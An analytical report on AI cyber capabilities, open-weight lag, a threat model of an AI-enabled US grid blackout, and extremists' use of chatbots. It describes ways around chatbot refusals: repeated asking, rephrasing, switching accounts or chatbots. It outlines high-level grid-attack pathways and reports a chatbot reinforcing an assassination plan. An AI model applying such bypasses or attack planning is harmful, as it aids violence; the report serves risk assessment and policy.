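According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model qualifies if it can either develop working zero-day attacks on many hardened real systems without human help or plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target given only a high-level goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave OpenAI plenty of room for judgement, so outside tests are a useful check.

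One such test used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra can attack many real products, but suggest that it still could not successfully attack the best-protected ones.

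The Critical rating obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. In its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would produce at least one answer about 59% of the time. Repeated attempts should also attract attention, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The effectiveness of the refusals therefore depends on how well OpenAI spots suspicious users.

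Developers can also limit who gets access to a model. Andy Ogles, who chaired the June hearing, said that one model, judged too dangerous for public release, had gone to roughly 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws before adversaries did. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

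### How soon open-weight models catch up

Restricting a model's release can only delay wider access to its capabilities, because open-weight models eventually reach the same level. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

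The lower figure comes from AISI's narrow puzzles. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and many puzzles. But a real attack requires stringing steps together, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant.

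Other assessments broadly agree. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, though it compared general ability, not just hacking. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimated a delay of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms rated GLM-5.2 higher, on a par with leading US models. However, the firms tested it on investigating incidents and finding flaws, not on complete attacks.

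If the same delay applies to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model will match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC's Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027, according to Diario TI. AISI warns that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open-weight developers can reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

Once such a model is released, its developer cannot withdraw it, and its built-in refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's puzzles, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Cost is not a major obstacle either. At advertised prices, a full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also clearly weaker, but an attacker with thousands of poorly protected targets may still prefer it, and the criminals using ARTEX mostly chose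 DeepSeek's models.

A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it, but it does little for an organisation that needs a year to replace a vulnerable machine. Restricting the best model also doesn't prevent attacks that older models can already carry out, such as guessing weak passwords.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same model can find a flaw for an attacker or for the company that wrote the software, so the advantage goes to whoever can act on the discovery sooner. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the defenders have to confirm the flaw, write and test a fix, and get every customer to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

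Jack Cable, chief executive of the security company Corridor, told the June hearing that Anthropic had used Mythos to find and disclose 1,500 vulnerabilities, and that only 6% of them, about 90, had been fixed. Some of the flaws were presumably recent, so the share should have risen since. But even after the maker releases a fix, customers stay exposed until they install it. Sandra Joyce of Google expected attackers to have the initiative in the short term for much the same reason, although she thought AI could eventually favour defenders permanently.

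The hopeful argument is strongest for software that developers have yet to write or can afford to rewrite, because they can check the code with AI before anyone else sees it. Cable pointed out that AI can also translate old programs into programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaw, for thousands of dollars instead of millions. But he warned that AI agents now write so much code that they create new flaws in bulk, and that 13% of the changes agents made at his own company's customers contained a vulnerability.

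*Cloud of War*, a report by the American Security Project, a US think tank, argues that defenders of critical infrastructure can prevail if they adopt AI quickly. It claims that operators have far more energy and computing power than their attackers, which would let them monitor their networks continuously. It also cites IBM research in which organisations with AI-assisted defences dealt with breaches 80 days faster on average and saved about $1.9 million per breach.

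Parts of this case are weak. Generating huge amounts of electricity does not give a power company's security staff a data centre or the people to run one, and a small water company has neither. Organisations that buy AI defences may also be better run in other ways, so the IBM figures probably overstate what the tools achieve. The think tank's own data end in September 2025, before any model could finish The Last Ones. Its most alarming figure, over 21 million downloads of AI attack tools in six months, includes downloads by legitimate testers as well as criminals. The argument that speed matters is stronger. According to figures cited in the report, the time attackers take to exploit a new flaw fell from 32 days in 2022 to five in 2025.

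Infrastructure operators often can't move that fast. The think tank itself points out that the software running power grids, hospitals and pipelines often can't be modernised without taking critical systems offline. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC's annual report found many old systems in energy and other critical sectors that weren't designed to connect to the internet. AI that watches for intruders could help these operators because it can work without changes to the old equipment, but someone still has to install it and respond to its alarms.

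Early access could widen the gap between large and small defenders. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected at the hearing that companies in favour with the government might get the best tools while others stayed exposed. He also feared that agencies with early access would keep some flaws secret for their own spying. Cable was less worried about access to the latest models, because most small operators have basic weaknesses that don't take advanced AI to find or fix. He wanted software makers to use the models to secure their products, which would protect customers without security staff.

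Attacks seem to be increasing. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Greater awareness may explain some of that rise. The count also leaves out attacks that defenders stopped with AI before anyone needed to report them, so it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from AI.

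Defenders could well end up with the advantage in newly written software, but attackers probably have it for the next few years in infrastructure that runs on old equipment. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised fixing flaws in exposed systems within hours and taking old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. A software company can do both, but a water company may have to keep an old system running because it controls the pumps.

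## A threat model of an AI-enabled attack on the US power grid

AISI's ranges test whether a model can take over a network. The damage from a real attack also depends on what the network controls and how quickly its operators recover. Few published risk models cover everything from the takeover to the resulting damage, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In July 2026, GovAI researcher Matthew van der Merwe published *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a threat model of one extreme case, an AI-enabled cyberattack that does $100 billion of economic damage.

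### From dollars to people without power

GovAI estimates that damage on this scale would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. The US grid serves 330 million people, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, so such a blackout would affect nearly a third of them.

The conversion seems reasonable. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, so $100 billion is about $143 per person per day. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or about $250 per person per day, so the estimated cost of a blackout is a little over half of what the affected people would normally produce. Backup generators and work made up later lower the cost, while spoiled goods and broken equipment raise it. The daily cost probably also rises as backup fuel runs out, so two weeks without power for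 50 million people could cost more than one week for 100 million.

A 2015 estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's is higher. In its scenario, malicious software disables 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, leaving 93 million people across 15 states without power, according to Fortune (2015). Lloyd's put the damage at between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2015). Even the lowest figure is about $2,600 per person affected, compared with $1,000 in GovAI's case. Longer outages or a wider count of indirect losses might explain the gap. If $2,600 per person is right for a one-week outage, a blackout affecting about 38 million people would cause $100 billion in damage.

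Lloyd's considered its scenario technologically possible but not necessarily likely, and gave it a benchmark return period of 200 years. This is equivalent to a 0.5% chance each year, or about 5% over a decade, if the annual chance is constant. The figure is an insurer's judgement rather than a measured rate, because no such attack has happened.

### Is it really four orders of magnitude beyond the record?

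GovAI estimates that the disruption in its scenario would be about 10,000 times that of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The natural comparison is the attack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the first confirmed case of hackers causing a power cut.

Sources roughly agree on the size of that attack but use different units. Hunton, summarising a report by the North American grid's reliability body, says 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)* gives about 230,000 customers, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives over 200,000 people. A customer is usually a household or business with one connection, so the number of people affected was probably higher than 230,000. The table shows how much the difference between customers and people matters. The hours and household size are assumptions, and the results are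 calculations, not GovAI's own figures.

| Assumption about the 2015 attack | Person-days without power | Size of GovAI's scenario in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 people for 3 hours | 28,750 | about 24,000 times larger |
| 230,000 people for 6 hours | 57,500 | about 12,000 times larger |
| 230,000 customers, 2.5 people each, for 6 hours | 143,750 | about 4,900 times larger |

All three ratios round to four orders of magnitude, so the claim holds for Ukraine in 2015. It probably holds for the 2016 attack on Kyiv too. Even if all of the city's roughly three million people had lost power for an hour, the total would have been only 125,000 person-days.

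A more recent case could weaken this comparison. A commentary in Fortune (2026) attributes a power outage in Venezuela on 3 January 2026 to a US cyber operation. If an operation like that cut off power to a million people for 12 hours, GovAI's scenario would still be 1,400 times larger, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

Other attacks on power systems did less damage. Poland's prime minister announced that the country had stopped a major attack on its grid in December 2025, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. In July 2026 a suspected Iran-linked attack took a British power plant offline for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The plant's capacity was only about 15 megawatts, and no customers lost power, according to LevelBlue's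 *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*. In the United States, the head of the electricity industry's threat-sharing centre testified in late 2025 that nobody had linked any loss of electricity to a cyberattack (The Washington Times, 2025).

### Two ways to cause a long blackout

Much of the difficulty of causing a long blackout is keeping the power off. The Ukrainian operators restored power within hours by switching to manual control, although their systems stayed limited for much longer. To cause a blackout that lasts a week, an attacker has to both cut the power and prevent operators from restoring it.

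GovAI studies two pathways. In one, the attacker physically damages critical grid equipment through the computers that control it. Some large transformers can take years to replace, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes, so the damage would remain after operators removed the intruder. The attacker would need access to the industrial control systems, enough engineering knowledge to cause harm despite the built-in protections, and the ability to do this at many sites.

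The other pathway is a cascading blackout, in which the loss of some parts of the grid overloads others until they fail too. The attacker needs to break less equipment this way. But operators design their networks to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator, so the attacker has to disable several important parts at almost the same moment. Operators can also restart an undamaged grid. To prevent that, the attacker must keep disrupting the recovery for days, against engineers who now know about the attack and can disconnect the affected computers.

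The first pathway requires more engineering skill, while the second needs better timing and longer access. Both need an attack on many targets.

### Why operational capacity is the main constraint

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either pathway, which makes it hard to monitor the danger with one test, such as whether a model can write a certain kind of attack code. A model could pass the test without bringing an attacker close to causing a blackout, and an attacker could find another way even if the model failed.

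GovAI identifies the constraint as operational capacity, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The Ukrainian case supports this. The hackers spent about six months on reconnaissance before they struck three power distributors within half an hour, causing an outage of a few hours. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, notes that they needed time, access and an understanding of how power systems work, but no zero-day vulnerabilities.

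A made-up example shows why the number of targets matters so much. Suppose an attack works only if 50 sites fail together, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance at each one. With exactly 50 sites prepared, the whole attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time. With 60 prepared, at least 50 of them fail about 97% of the time. The attacker is no better at hacking in the second case but has done 20% more preparation. (Real chances are not independent, since one utility that notices an intruder can warn the rest.)

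AI agents are good at repeating work across many targets, so they could partly ease this constraint. The division below is a judgement based on the intrusions and tests known by December 2026, and does not come from GovAI.

| Part of the operation | What agents could supply | What still needs people, access or equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ways in | Checking many networks at once | Entry to systems with no outside connection |
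| Understanding each site | Reading manuals and stolen documents | Local knowledge that nobody wrote down |
| Preparing the attack | Writing and correcting code | Real equipment to test it on |
| Coordination | Tracking many intrusions and their timing | Access that stays hidden for months |
| Prolonging the blackout | Reacting quickly to changes in the network | A way back in after engineers disconnect it |
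| Deciding to attack | Very little | A group that accepts the consequences |

Agents already did some of the work in the middle column during the 2025 espionage campaign. But errors like the ones Claude made there would matter more in an attack on the grid. A wrong password delays a spy by a few minutes, but acting on a false belief about a substation could reveal the whole operation, because a failed attempt on physical equipment is hard to hide and may prompt every other utility to look for intruders.

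Access may be the easiest item in the right-hand column to obtain. The researcher writing in Fortune found thousands of critical devices visible on the public internet, including substation relays. In 2023, one campaign compromised 22 Danish energy companies through flaws in their firewalls, according to Power Magazine. Some had to operate disconnected from the wider network, but the campaign is not known to have caused a blackout. Turning access into a long power cut is much harder than gaining it.

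Experts disagree about whether the grid's fragmentation helps the attacker. CSIS counts more than 7,300 power plants and lists fragmented regulation among the reasons US energy is vulnerable. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that spreading generation and storage over many small sites would make the grid more resilient, because an attacker would have to disrupt far more targets. APL's argument is stronger if the attacker's main constraint is operational capacity and the small sites do not all depend on the same software or supplier. AI agents weaken this argument as they reduce the effort needed to attack each additional target.

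### The advice on risk thresholds

AI developers and governments set capability thresholds, levels of danger at which a model must have stronger safeguards. GovAI concludes, for reasons that depend on who the attacker is, that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor threshold for requiring costly safeguards against that specific scenario.

An AI system that let low-skilled people direct attacks on hundreds of targets would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere, so other thresholds should apply first. Top-tier states may already have the required capacity, so AI would change less for them. Fear of retaliation or escalation also appears to deter them outside active conflict. Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, made the same point in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), warning that an American response might not be limited to cyberspace.

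The argument about retaliation is the weaker of the two. It assumes that the United States would know whom to punish, but *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace. The argument is also less convincing for groups with no territory to defend. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that small non-state groups may be more willing to attack infrastructure because they fear retaliation less. AI could make the most difference to capable states already at war with the United States, or to well-funded groups working for such a state, because they are highly skilled and have less reason to hold back. Several of the former officials Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack, and deterrence offers less protection against accidents.

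GovAI suggests that a $10 billion attack would be qualitatively easier and might make a more useful threshold. If the cost per person-day stayed the same, such an attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week, which is still about 1,200 times the size of the Ukrainian attack. GovAI still considers the larger scenario useful for understanding the wider range of attacks on infrastructure.

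### Objections to the choice of threshold

The $100 billion threshold is only one possible choice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths as examples of catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a legal benchmark of $1 billion, which at the same rate equals the losses from a week without power for a million people. A model could plausibly help with an attack at the lower level long before it could help with one at the higher level, so the choice of threshold largely determines when a model triggers a warning.

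Sceptics can point out that even a $10 billion attack would only match NotPetya. John Halstead of GovAI said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya may have been the costliest cyberattack in history. One expert in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* survey believed that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Both can be true because the second figure covers many separate attacks and includes harm that might have occurred without AI.

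Attackers may also deliberately keep the damage below a high threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a leading cyber power that cuts off electricity to about a million US customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. This is a more believable aim for a state than a week-long blackout of a third of the country, but a threshold of $100 billion in damage would exclude it.

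Damage in dollars is a poor measure of attacks that kill. If each death counts as $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use, an attack that killed 1,000 people would add $10 billion to the damage, a tenth of GovAI's figure. In the survey's examples, an attack that killed 10,000 people and did $50 billion of other damage would fall short on both deaths and damage. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, was particularly worried about hospitals, according to Axios, and other former officials thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one. Hackers hit more than 30 US water utilities in July 2026, around the time of the attack on the British power plant. A threshold based on deaths or on the number of essential services affected would suit such cases better.

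Johansmeyer (2025) examined grid cyberattacks as a possible cause of civil unrest and found that the chain of events from attack to unrest could easily break and had no precedent. He fears that persistent worry about the grid diverts money and attention from more pressing threats. His argument supports GovAI's advice against costly measures for this one scenario. It is weaker as a forecast because it relies on past attackers, almost all of whom lacked capable AI agents.

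### How long the constraint will last

GovAI's conclusion depends on agents remaining unable to coordinate attacks on this scale, and it was published five months before GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest range. At that model's median cost per successful run, 100 such attacks would cost about $17,000 in model use, which a state or a large criminal group could easily afford. However, the range had no human defenders, and breaking into it did not involve damaging physical equipment.

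*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models extra AI-enabled attacks as a fraction of the existing number, but it notes that the volume of attacks may come to depend on how capable AI is rather than on how many attackers there are. Operational capacity could then grow very quickly, and a threat model based on the size of today's hacking teams would be out of date.

The constraint will probably ease gradually, because agents can take over research, coding and record-keeping faster than they can obtain test equipment or get back into a system that engineers have disconnected. An agent able to direct hundreds of intrusions could also attack companies and hospitals, which take much less engineering to damage. This supports GovAI's view that other dangers should become apparent before attacks on the grid do, but they might give only months of warning.

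Defenders can use some of that time. According to S&P Global, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to fix vulnerabilities together before attackers exploit them. It also told federal agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools. An attacker needs to hit many targets for a blackout to spread, so protecting even some of them could stop it from spreading.

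### The cheaper route: sabotage in Germany

People can also attack a power grid physically. On 1 September 2026, unidentified attackers used homemade projectiles to damage high-voltage lines near the Jänschwalde power plant in eastern Germany. The grid operator reported brief interruptions but no effect on the public supply (Simsek, 2026, *German police probe sabotage attempt on Brandenburg power plant*).

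That evening an incident near a substation at Rommerskirchen, in western Germany, knocked out five power plant units totaling 4.2 gigawatts. Police treated it as a deliberate act. The lost capacity was 280 times that of the British plant that hackers had taken offline in July, but consumers again kept their power. The owner expected to restore 2.6 gigawatts the next day and the rest by the weekend, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case*.

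Investigators considered whether a foreign state or left-wing extremists had carried out the western attack. On 3 September a passer-by found a suspicious device near another substation, in Dormagen. By the next day police were searching for a man who had claimed responsibility for the earlier attacks, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates new attempted sabotage at power substation* (2026).

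Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) concluded that low-tech attacks can, for now, do much more real-world damage than rogue agents. That seems right for local damage. An arson attack in Berlin in January 2026 caused a blackout that lasted several days (Wehrmann, *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks*, 2026). A three-day outage needs to affect only about 20,000 people to exceed the middle estimate for the 2015 attack on Ukraine, which hackers spent half a year preparing.

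The September attacks also illustrate why a national blackout is difficult to cause by any method, since saboteurs face the same coordination problem as hackers. Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian expert on blackouts, told The Insider that an attacker would have to take out several critical components in different regions at the same time to exhaust the European grid's reserves. He considered this possible but not straightforward, and warned that an unexpected extra fault could still start a cascade.

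However, each additional physical target requires someone to bring materials to the site and risk arrest, whereas a hacking operation can reuse much of its work. Sabotage probably takes fewer resources to cause one local blackout, but hacking has more potential to scale to many targets with little extra effort. AI agents reduce the effort of hacking many targets much more than the effort of visiting them. A chatbot might still help a saboteur choose a target or plan an attack on a substation, but it can't supply the people to carry it out.

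## Twelve extremist plots in which attackers used chatbots

Extremists have already asked chatbots for help in planning violence, a danger that Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, once called "purely theoretical". In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, published *Tell me how to make a bomb*, a study of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters used chatbots. The study covers 15 people. Six of the plots ended in completed attacks, which killed 12 people and injured at least 46.

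ICCT included only plots in which a chatbot had an operational role, meaning it helped someone prepare the violence. This leaves out the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. ICCT included both "extremist" and terrorist plots, so a case presumably doesn't have to meet a legal definition of terrorism. Eleven of the twelve plots date from 2025 or 2026.

The 12 plots involved 15 people, so at least nine plots had a single participant. People who plan alone have no experienced accomplice to consult, so they may benefit more from a chatbot than a group would. Eight of the plots involved ChatGPT, but it is also the best-known chatbot, so this may reflect its popularity more than any weakness in its safeguards.

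### What the plotters wanted from a chatbot

The plotters used chatbots for help with weapons, targets, timing and manifestos, and for encouragement. The table's comparison of chatbots with other sources of help is a judgement and does not come from ICCT.

| Purpose | What a chatbot can add | What a plotter could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Plain explanations and answers to follow-up questions | Websites, manuals, other extremists |
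| Targets | A quick summary of public information | Maps, news reports, a visit |
| Timing | Public schedules gathered in one place | The venue's own website |
| Manifestos | Drafting, editing and translation | The plotter's own writing, or an older manifesto |
| Encouragement | Personal replies at any hour, often in agreement | Friends, online forums, a recruiter |

When attackers ask about weapons, targets and timing, a chatbot mostly saves them effort. Encouragement is different because they would otherwise usually have to seek it from another person, who might object or call the police.

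Public accounts often don't separate these purposes. In May 2026, for example, police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian man over an alleged plot to attack a museum or a Jewish site in Paris. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports that, according to investigators, he used AI to help plan it. That could range from asking for possible targets to looking up opening hours. In August, Montreal police were similarly vague about the role of AI in a school attack they suspected a teenager of planning.

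### Would a search engine have been enough?

Three cases with somewhat more detail give different answers.

In June 2025 police arrested a man accused of throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York. He claimed to have "used AI" to help make it, according to *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025), an analysis by a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. The evidence Wells presents for the chatbot's role is the suspect's own claim. The chatbot may have saved him time or explained something he didn't understand, but a search engine would probably have been enough, since people were making crude bombs from online instructions long before chatbots existed.

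A month earlier, a 16-year-old had carried out a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. A search engine could not have drafted the manifesto for him. But a stabbing takes very little technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably didn't make the attack much more dangerous, unless it strengthened his resolve.

The third case predates ChatGPT. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wanted revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and its replies strengthened his desire to carry it out. Yeo (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Recruit* that the chatbot reinforced beliefs Chail already held, but was not the main source of his extremism.

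No search engine could have done that, and although a friend could have, most would have tried to stop him. The chatbot's contribution was therefore more distinctive in Chail's case than in the other plots, although nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor without it. The contribution also didn't depend on dangerous technical information, so a filter that looks only for questions about weapons could have missed it.

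### A longer list of cases

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, had counted 30 such cases worldwide by July 2026, in which more than 70 people died (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). One is the explosion at the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. The organisation found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack.

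This list came out almost four months before ICCT's study, so more recent attacks can't explain why it is longer. It is longer partly because ICCT left out Asia, Africa and the Middle East. The Delhi attack alone would have changed ICCT's death toll considerably. The two organisations may also differ on how much AI involvement is needed for a plot to count.

The number of cases also depends on how terrorism is defined. Besides the attacks in Pirkkala and New York, Wells discusses a man who used AI in his planning and died by suicide in an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025. Wells considers it unclear whether at least two of the three cases were terrorism, so a researcher could count all three or leave out most of them.

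These lists count deaths in attacks where somebody used AI, whether or not AI caused them. Tech Against Terrorism's cases average more than two deaths each and ICCT's average one, but attackers in some countries have easier access to explosives or belong to larger groups, so the difference doesn't mean that AI was twice as helpful outside the West.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Neither list is designed to include armed groups that use chatbots routinely. The best evidence on such a group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. Her July 2026 report draws on 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

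Former members told Juelich that both of the movement's rival factions had set up AI units behind the front line. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed their questions to a commander or a unit member, who asked a chatbot and sent back the answer. The units also managed paid subscriptions to several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

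Foreign jihadists taught selected commanders how to use the chatbots. In the faction aligned with Islamic State, trainers came to the camps repeatedly between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters attended one session. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users asked in another way, went to the trainers for help or switched accounts. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools, so users could also switch chatbots, which makes one developer's refusal less effective if another developer's chatbot will answer.

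The factions asked chatbots for advice at every stage of an attack. Beforehand, they used them to identify captured weapons and to try to make their bombs more powerful. Afterwards, they asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that 20 men were sometimes enough.

Government forces had dug trenches to stop attacks by fighters on motorcycles, so one faction used AI to learn how to copy a jump from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

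The study does not fully support ICCT's claim that the interviews demonstrate that terrorist groups already use chatbots to improve their operations. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Mohammed (2026) points out in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the accounts record what former members believed, without independent verification or records from the chatbot companies. Former members might also credit AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers, who presumably had other expertise too.

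Still, the accounts are fairly convincing evidence that the factions used chatbots in some organised way. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade. Members of two factions hostile to each other described similar arrangements, and details such as the deaths on motorcycles don't sound like boasting.

Juelich argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that many small gains can add up to a new ability, though she accepts that the known cases have not reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks that AI experts warn about. Former members told her that AI had played an important role when they learned to use drones as weapons. She also says that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code in place of a software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

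### Propaganda and recruitment

Extremists' most visible use of AI is propaganda, but there is little evidence that it has won them many followers. The main benefit may be translation. In the early 2010s an Indonesian militant, Aman Abdurrahman, built his reputation by translating jihadist texts from Arabic in prison, and Yeo points out that AI now lets groups translate texts without such people. AI also makes pictures and videos cheaply. Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but did not use them regularly. Wells cites an analysis of British far-right groups and personalities that found AI-generated material in only about 2% of their posts on X between January and May 2025. Extremists may also find it harder to get noticed, since everyone else can produce more content too.

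Recruitment could change more if agents take over the recruiter's work. Yeo, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, finds no evidence so far that any organised group uses chatbots to radicalise people. But he worries that an agent could search for vulnerable people, contact them under a false identity and keep up thousands of personal conversations, a job that until now has taken a charismatic person a lot of time. Hall has moved towards a similar view since his earlier verdict, and now warns that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", as quoted by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Yeo thinks the weak point is first contact, because the agent needs social media accounts to reach anyone. He wants laws against unsolicited contact by AI agents, and better checks that a human is behind each account.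 The checks look more promising than the laws, since a recruiter who already breaks terrorism law is unlikely to obey a rule about agents. However, they would also take away some of the anonymity of many innocent users.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics among terrorism researchers accept that extremists use chatbots. They argue that analysts should judge a technology by its capability, availability and effect, and that it can do well on one of these and badly on another. Capability is what the tool can do for an attacker, which may be less than the attacker believes. Availability is how easily the attacker can get and use it. Effect is the physical damage that results and the change in what people think and fear.

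Chatbots do best on availability, since many are free and almost anyone can use them. But few people use the internet in some of the places where terrorism is worst. In 2025, only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique did.

Extremists' capability is more doubtful. Chatbots speed up research on targets, but they draw largely on information that was already online and sometimes invent facts. Sceptics therefore say that chatbots have so far made extremists more efficient, and see little evidence of new abilities. They expect the need for skill and practice to remain the main obstacle to using chemical or biological weapons. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show that it can make serious use of them.

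The evidence is weakest on whether AI has led to more attacks or more recruits. Nobody has shown that it has, and sceptics doubt that it easily could. People tend to resist persuasion, and radicalisation usually depends on personal circumstances and relationships that are hard to automate.

Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but much more conservative about weapons. They usually choose weapons that are cheap, easy to get and simple to use, as Broekaert and Clarke note in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank. While political leaders were warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating computer viruses, terrorists were killing people with knives and vehicles. Researchers still can't confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

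Sceptics add that security agencies have limited staff and money, and that what they spend on hypothetical AI plots is not available for ordinary ones. Repeated warnings can also make a threat seem more likely without any new evidence. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. More recently, NDTV reports, the CIA director compared terrorists' plans for AI to "digital nuclear weapons", but nothing in the twelve plots ICCT describes is close to that.

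If agencies have to choose, sceptics want them to concentrate on hacking by states and criminals. The intrusions of 2025 and 2026 support that priority for now, because they reached hundreds of organisations, including banks and government agencies, while few of the extremist plots are known to have targeted critical infrastructure.

### Slow adoption

Wells also argued in September 2025 that terrorists had experimented with AI for about three years, but mostly piecemeal and often without repeating the experiment. According to Wells, none of the publicly known cases appeared to show AI providing anything that would have been hard to get by other means.

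Wells compared terrorists with organised criminals, who had taken up AI much faster for fraud, fake identity documents and hacking. The comparison helps to rule out difficulty and expense as reasons for terrorists' slower uptake, because criminals would have struggled with them too. An ageing leadership is also a poor explanation, because long-established criminal groups adopted AI anyway. Ideology may be part of the reason, since criminals have few scruples about which tools they use. But Wells thought it possible that terrorists had tried AI and decided their existing methods worked well enough.

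The comparison is imperfect because criminals and terrorists want different things. AI helps a fraudster directly, since a convincing fake message is most of the crime, but a terrorist with a convincing plan still has to carry it out.

### Testing both sides against the plots

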